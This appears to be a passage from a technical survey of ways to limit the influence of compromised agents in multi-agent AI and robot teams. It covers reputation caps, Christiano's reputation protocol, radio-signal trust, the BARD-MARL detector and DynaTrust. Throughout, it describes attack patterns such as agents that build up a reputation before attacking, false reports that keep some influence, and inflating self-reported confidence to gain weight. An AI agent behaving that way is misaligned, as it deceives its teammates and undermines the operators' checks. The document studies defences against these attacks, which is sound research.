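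In eight tests on programming tasks, three of ten agents built up a reputation and then attacked, either all together or a few at a time. MiniRep solved more tasks than the best competing method in five tests, tied in two and lost one. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because each test had 100 tasks and the wins were by one to three tasks. The benefit was clearer on mathematics problems, where accuracy averaged 62.0% over all the attacks in the study, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. A receiver can check the current answer when every agent has the same question, but it has no comparable way to check a decisive sender's report of something only that sender has seen.

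Records that only count good and bad reports also let a sender keep some influence while it continues to file false ones. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents report one another's misconduct, and an agent's reputation is roughly the fraction of its reports that turned out to be valid. An agent that files two false reports for every valid one can keep a reputation of about 1/3 indefinitely. Penalizing false reports more heavily lowers that reputation but doesn't bring it to zero. The Influence Limiter avoids this because it adds up the amount of harm, so each false report uses up some of the sender's allowance, which it has to earn back.

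However, Resnick and Sami count only the immediate harm from a rating, not the damage it does to later predictions. They warn that attackers can exploit this because a recommender's response to a rating is easy to predict. Agents that exchange messages over several rounds have the same weakness. If a false report persuades three honest teammates to repeat it in the next round, the receiver attributes the resulting error to them and lowers their ceilings, but may not lower the attacker's.

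### An expert without a record

The rule helps least when the team needs an expert on its first step. The allowance in the example caps the weight of a new expert's report at 0.1. In the earlier model of a team of eight, where uninformed teammates send random noise, the aggregate would then point in the right direction only 62% of the time.

An operator can give some agents a larger starting allowance, for example because they passed tests before deployment. The total net harm is then at most the sum of the compromised agents' starting allowances. A team could give its scout 0.65 and seven teammates 0.05 each, and the total would still be 1. But this is safe only if the scout is harder to compromise than the others, because an attacker can see from the unequal allowances which agent to target.

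### Christiano's protocol

The Influence Limiter needs many reports from the same source to the same target. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a large community in which the same two users may never meet twice. In each round, two users meet at random and decide whether to interact. Each then learns its own payoff, which lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. This feedback can be very noisy. For example, a user who receives nothing from a promised favour may not know whether the other user cheated or was just unlucky.

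A central planner keeps a table with the probability that each pair should interact. All the probabilities start at 1, and after every round a learning algorithm lowers some and raises others. For a community of $N$ users after $T$ rounds, Christiano proves that the honest users' total payoff falls short of an ideal by at most the order of

$$\rho\,\sqrt[3]{NT^2}$$

The ideal is what the honest users would have earned by interacting only with one another. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so the planner doesn't need to know who is honest. It requires some balance between the two sides' payoffs, or a way for users to compensate each other. The paper, which appeared at a learning-theory conference in 2016, also proves that no protocol can reduce the shortfall from this ideal below the order of $\rho\sqrt{NT}$.

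With $k$ rounds per user, the shortfall per round is on the order of $\rho/\sqrt[3]{k}$, so a thousand times as many rounds would reduce it by a factor of ten. Christiano estimates that a useful guarantee would take tens of thousands of interactions per user, which tighter bounds might reduce to hundreds.

Each added dishonest user can cause the community a loss that grows with $k$, whereas the Influence Limiter holds the loss at $c/n$. Christiano says the bounds are too weak to discourage an attacker from creating false identities, and suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit to cover the damage they might do. The shortfall is also proportional to $\rho$, the largest possible payoff, so one decision with very high stakes weakens the guarantee for all the others. The protocol is better suited to a large marketplace of software agents than to eight drones on a short mission.

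### Evidence from the radio signal

Robots can get evidence about a sender from the physical properties of its radio signal, such as the direction it comes from, without judging the sender's reports. These properties are hard to fake. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) assume that each message comes with a trust reading between 0 and 1 based on such properties. The readings average above 0.5 for legitimate robots and below 0.5 for malicious ones, though any single reading may be misleading.

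Each robot subtracts 0.5 from every reading and keeps a running total for each neighbour. If the total is zero or more, the robot trusts that neighbour and includes it in a plain average with its own value. If the total is negative, the neighbour gets a weight of zero. When a malicious robot's readings average $0.5 - E$, the probability that a neighbour still trusts it at step $t$ is at most

$$e^{-2E^2(t+1)}$$

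Early mistakes are common, so the robots also keep returning to their own starting value $x_0$, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but with a weight $\lambda_t$ that falls towards zero as evidence accumulates:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda_t x_0 + (1 - \lambda_t) \times (\text{average of trusted values})$$

These two parts together bound the malicious robot's weight. A trusted neighbour shares the average with at least the robot itself, so it gets at most half. The malicious robot's expected weight at step $t$ is therefore at most

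$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda_t)\,e^{-2E^2(t+1)}$$

The first factor in brackets keeps this small at the start, and the exponential keeps it small later. Its sum over all steps is finite, so the total damage stays bounded even if the robots run forever. Ballotta and colleagues prove a corresponding bound on how far the final agreement can be from the value the legitimate robots would have reached alone.

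In one simulation, two groups of ten vehicles had to agree on a common speed while ten malicious vehicles always reported the maximum. Every legitimate vehicle had two legitimate and two malicious neighbours. About 40% of the trust readings for malicious vehicles and 35% of those for legitimate ones were wrong. At these error rates, the formula guarantees a misclassification rate below 1% only after about 450 messages.

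An earlier method collects readings for 200 steps before it starts averaging. At similar failure rates, its average final error was 0.14, compared with 0.027 for the gradual method, on a speed scale from 0 to 40. In failed runs, its error was 4.1, compared with 0.58. A slower decline in $\lambda_t$ makes the agreement more accurate but delays it.

Because the trust readings don't depend on content, a sender with decisive information doesn't lose trust by reporting something surprising. The readings may be much less useful against a genuine drone with compromised software, since its signal still comes from the right radio in the right place. The vehicles were also looking for an average, so no single sender had the answer. If a legitimate scout had to send a decisive report in its first message, the receiver would ignore it 35% of the time. By a normal approximation, the chance of ignoring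 it falls to about 11% after ten messages.

### Detecting faulty traffic lights

Murimi's BARD-MARL infers which agents are compromised from their behaviour. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction in a simulated grid, and a trained policy selects which neighbours' messages to use. After a period of operation, the detector summarizes how each agent moved between types of traffic situation and action. It combines this summary with how strongly the policy used the agent's communication links, then ranks the agents by how unusual they are.

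Murimi tested four attacks, in which compromised agents always chose the same traffic-light phase, received inverted queue information, received random noise, or steered several junctions towards the same phase. Murimi measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Grid and attack, 10% of agents compromised | Evidence used | AUC |
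|---|---|---|
| 25 agents, inverted information | Behaviour and links | 0.843 |
| 25 agents, coordinated | Behaviour only | 0.917 |
| 100 agents, fixed phase | Behaviour and links | 0.982 |
| 100 agents, coordinated | Behaviour and links | 0.982 |

These were among the best results. The version of the detector that did best on the large grid averaged only 0.581 with 25 agents and 0.727 with 100, across all attacks and with 10%, 20% and 30% of agents compromised. Against random noise on the large grid, it scored 0.541, hardly better than guessing.

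The detector was also given the number of compromised agents and flagged exactly that many. In the coordinated attack on the 100-agent grid, about 78% of the flagged agents were compromised and the rest were honest. A real operator wouldn't know how many agents were compromised. If the system always flagged the ten most unusual agents, it would cut off ten honest ones whenever there was no attack.

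BARD-MARL sets the attention weights of flagged neighbours to zero without retraining the policy. Murimi evaluated the effect on traffic separately, and the results were much weaker than the detection scores. The response didn't meet the preset success criteria across all conditions, and in one random-noise condition it made traffic significantly worse. Cutting off an honest agent removes useful information. Even if the agent is compromised, the trained policy may perform poorly with a neighbour missing.

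### A false alarm about the decisive sender

Whether to cut off a flagged sender depends on the probability $q$ that it is compromised. Let $C$ be the cost of following a false report and $G$ the cost of losing an honest one. Setting the sender's weight to zero is worthwhile if

$$qC > (1-q)G$$

At $q = 0.78$, this holds unless losing the honest report costs more than about 3.5 times as much as following a lie.

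But $q$ is likely to be lower for a decisive sender than for the average flagged agent, because detectors look for unusual behaviour and a scout behaves differently from other agents. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are compromised, and a detector flags 80% of them but only 2% of ordinary honest agents. About 82% of its flags are then correct. If the detector would flag an honest scout 40% of the time because of its unusual job, a flag on the scout is correct only 18% of the time. Cutting the scout off would then be a mistake unless a false report did at least 4.5 times as much harm as losing a true one.

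A less drastic response is to scale a sender's weight by how much it is trusted. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against agents that turn malicious after a period of good behaviour, does this when a jury of agents judges whether an instruction is dangerous. It weights each juror's vote by the juror's trust score times the confidence the juror reports. A juror can therefore raise its own weight by reporting more confidence. One with a trust score of 0.2 that reports full confidence counts slightly more than one with a score of 0.9 that reports a confidence of 0.2.

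Lowering the flagged sender's ceiling avoids that problem, because its weight can't exceed the ceiling however confident it claims to be. At a ceiling of 0.1 with $V = 1$, a compromised sender can shift the aggregate by at most 0.2. If the flagged sender is an honest scout, its report still reaches the policy at up to a tenth of its full strength. That may be too little to turn the receiver east, but it could be enough to make it send another drone to look.
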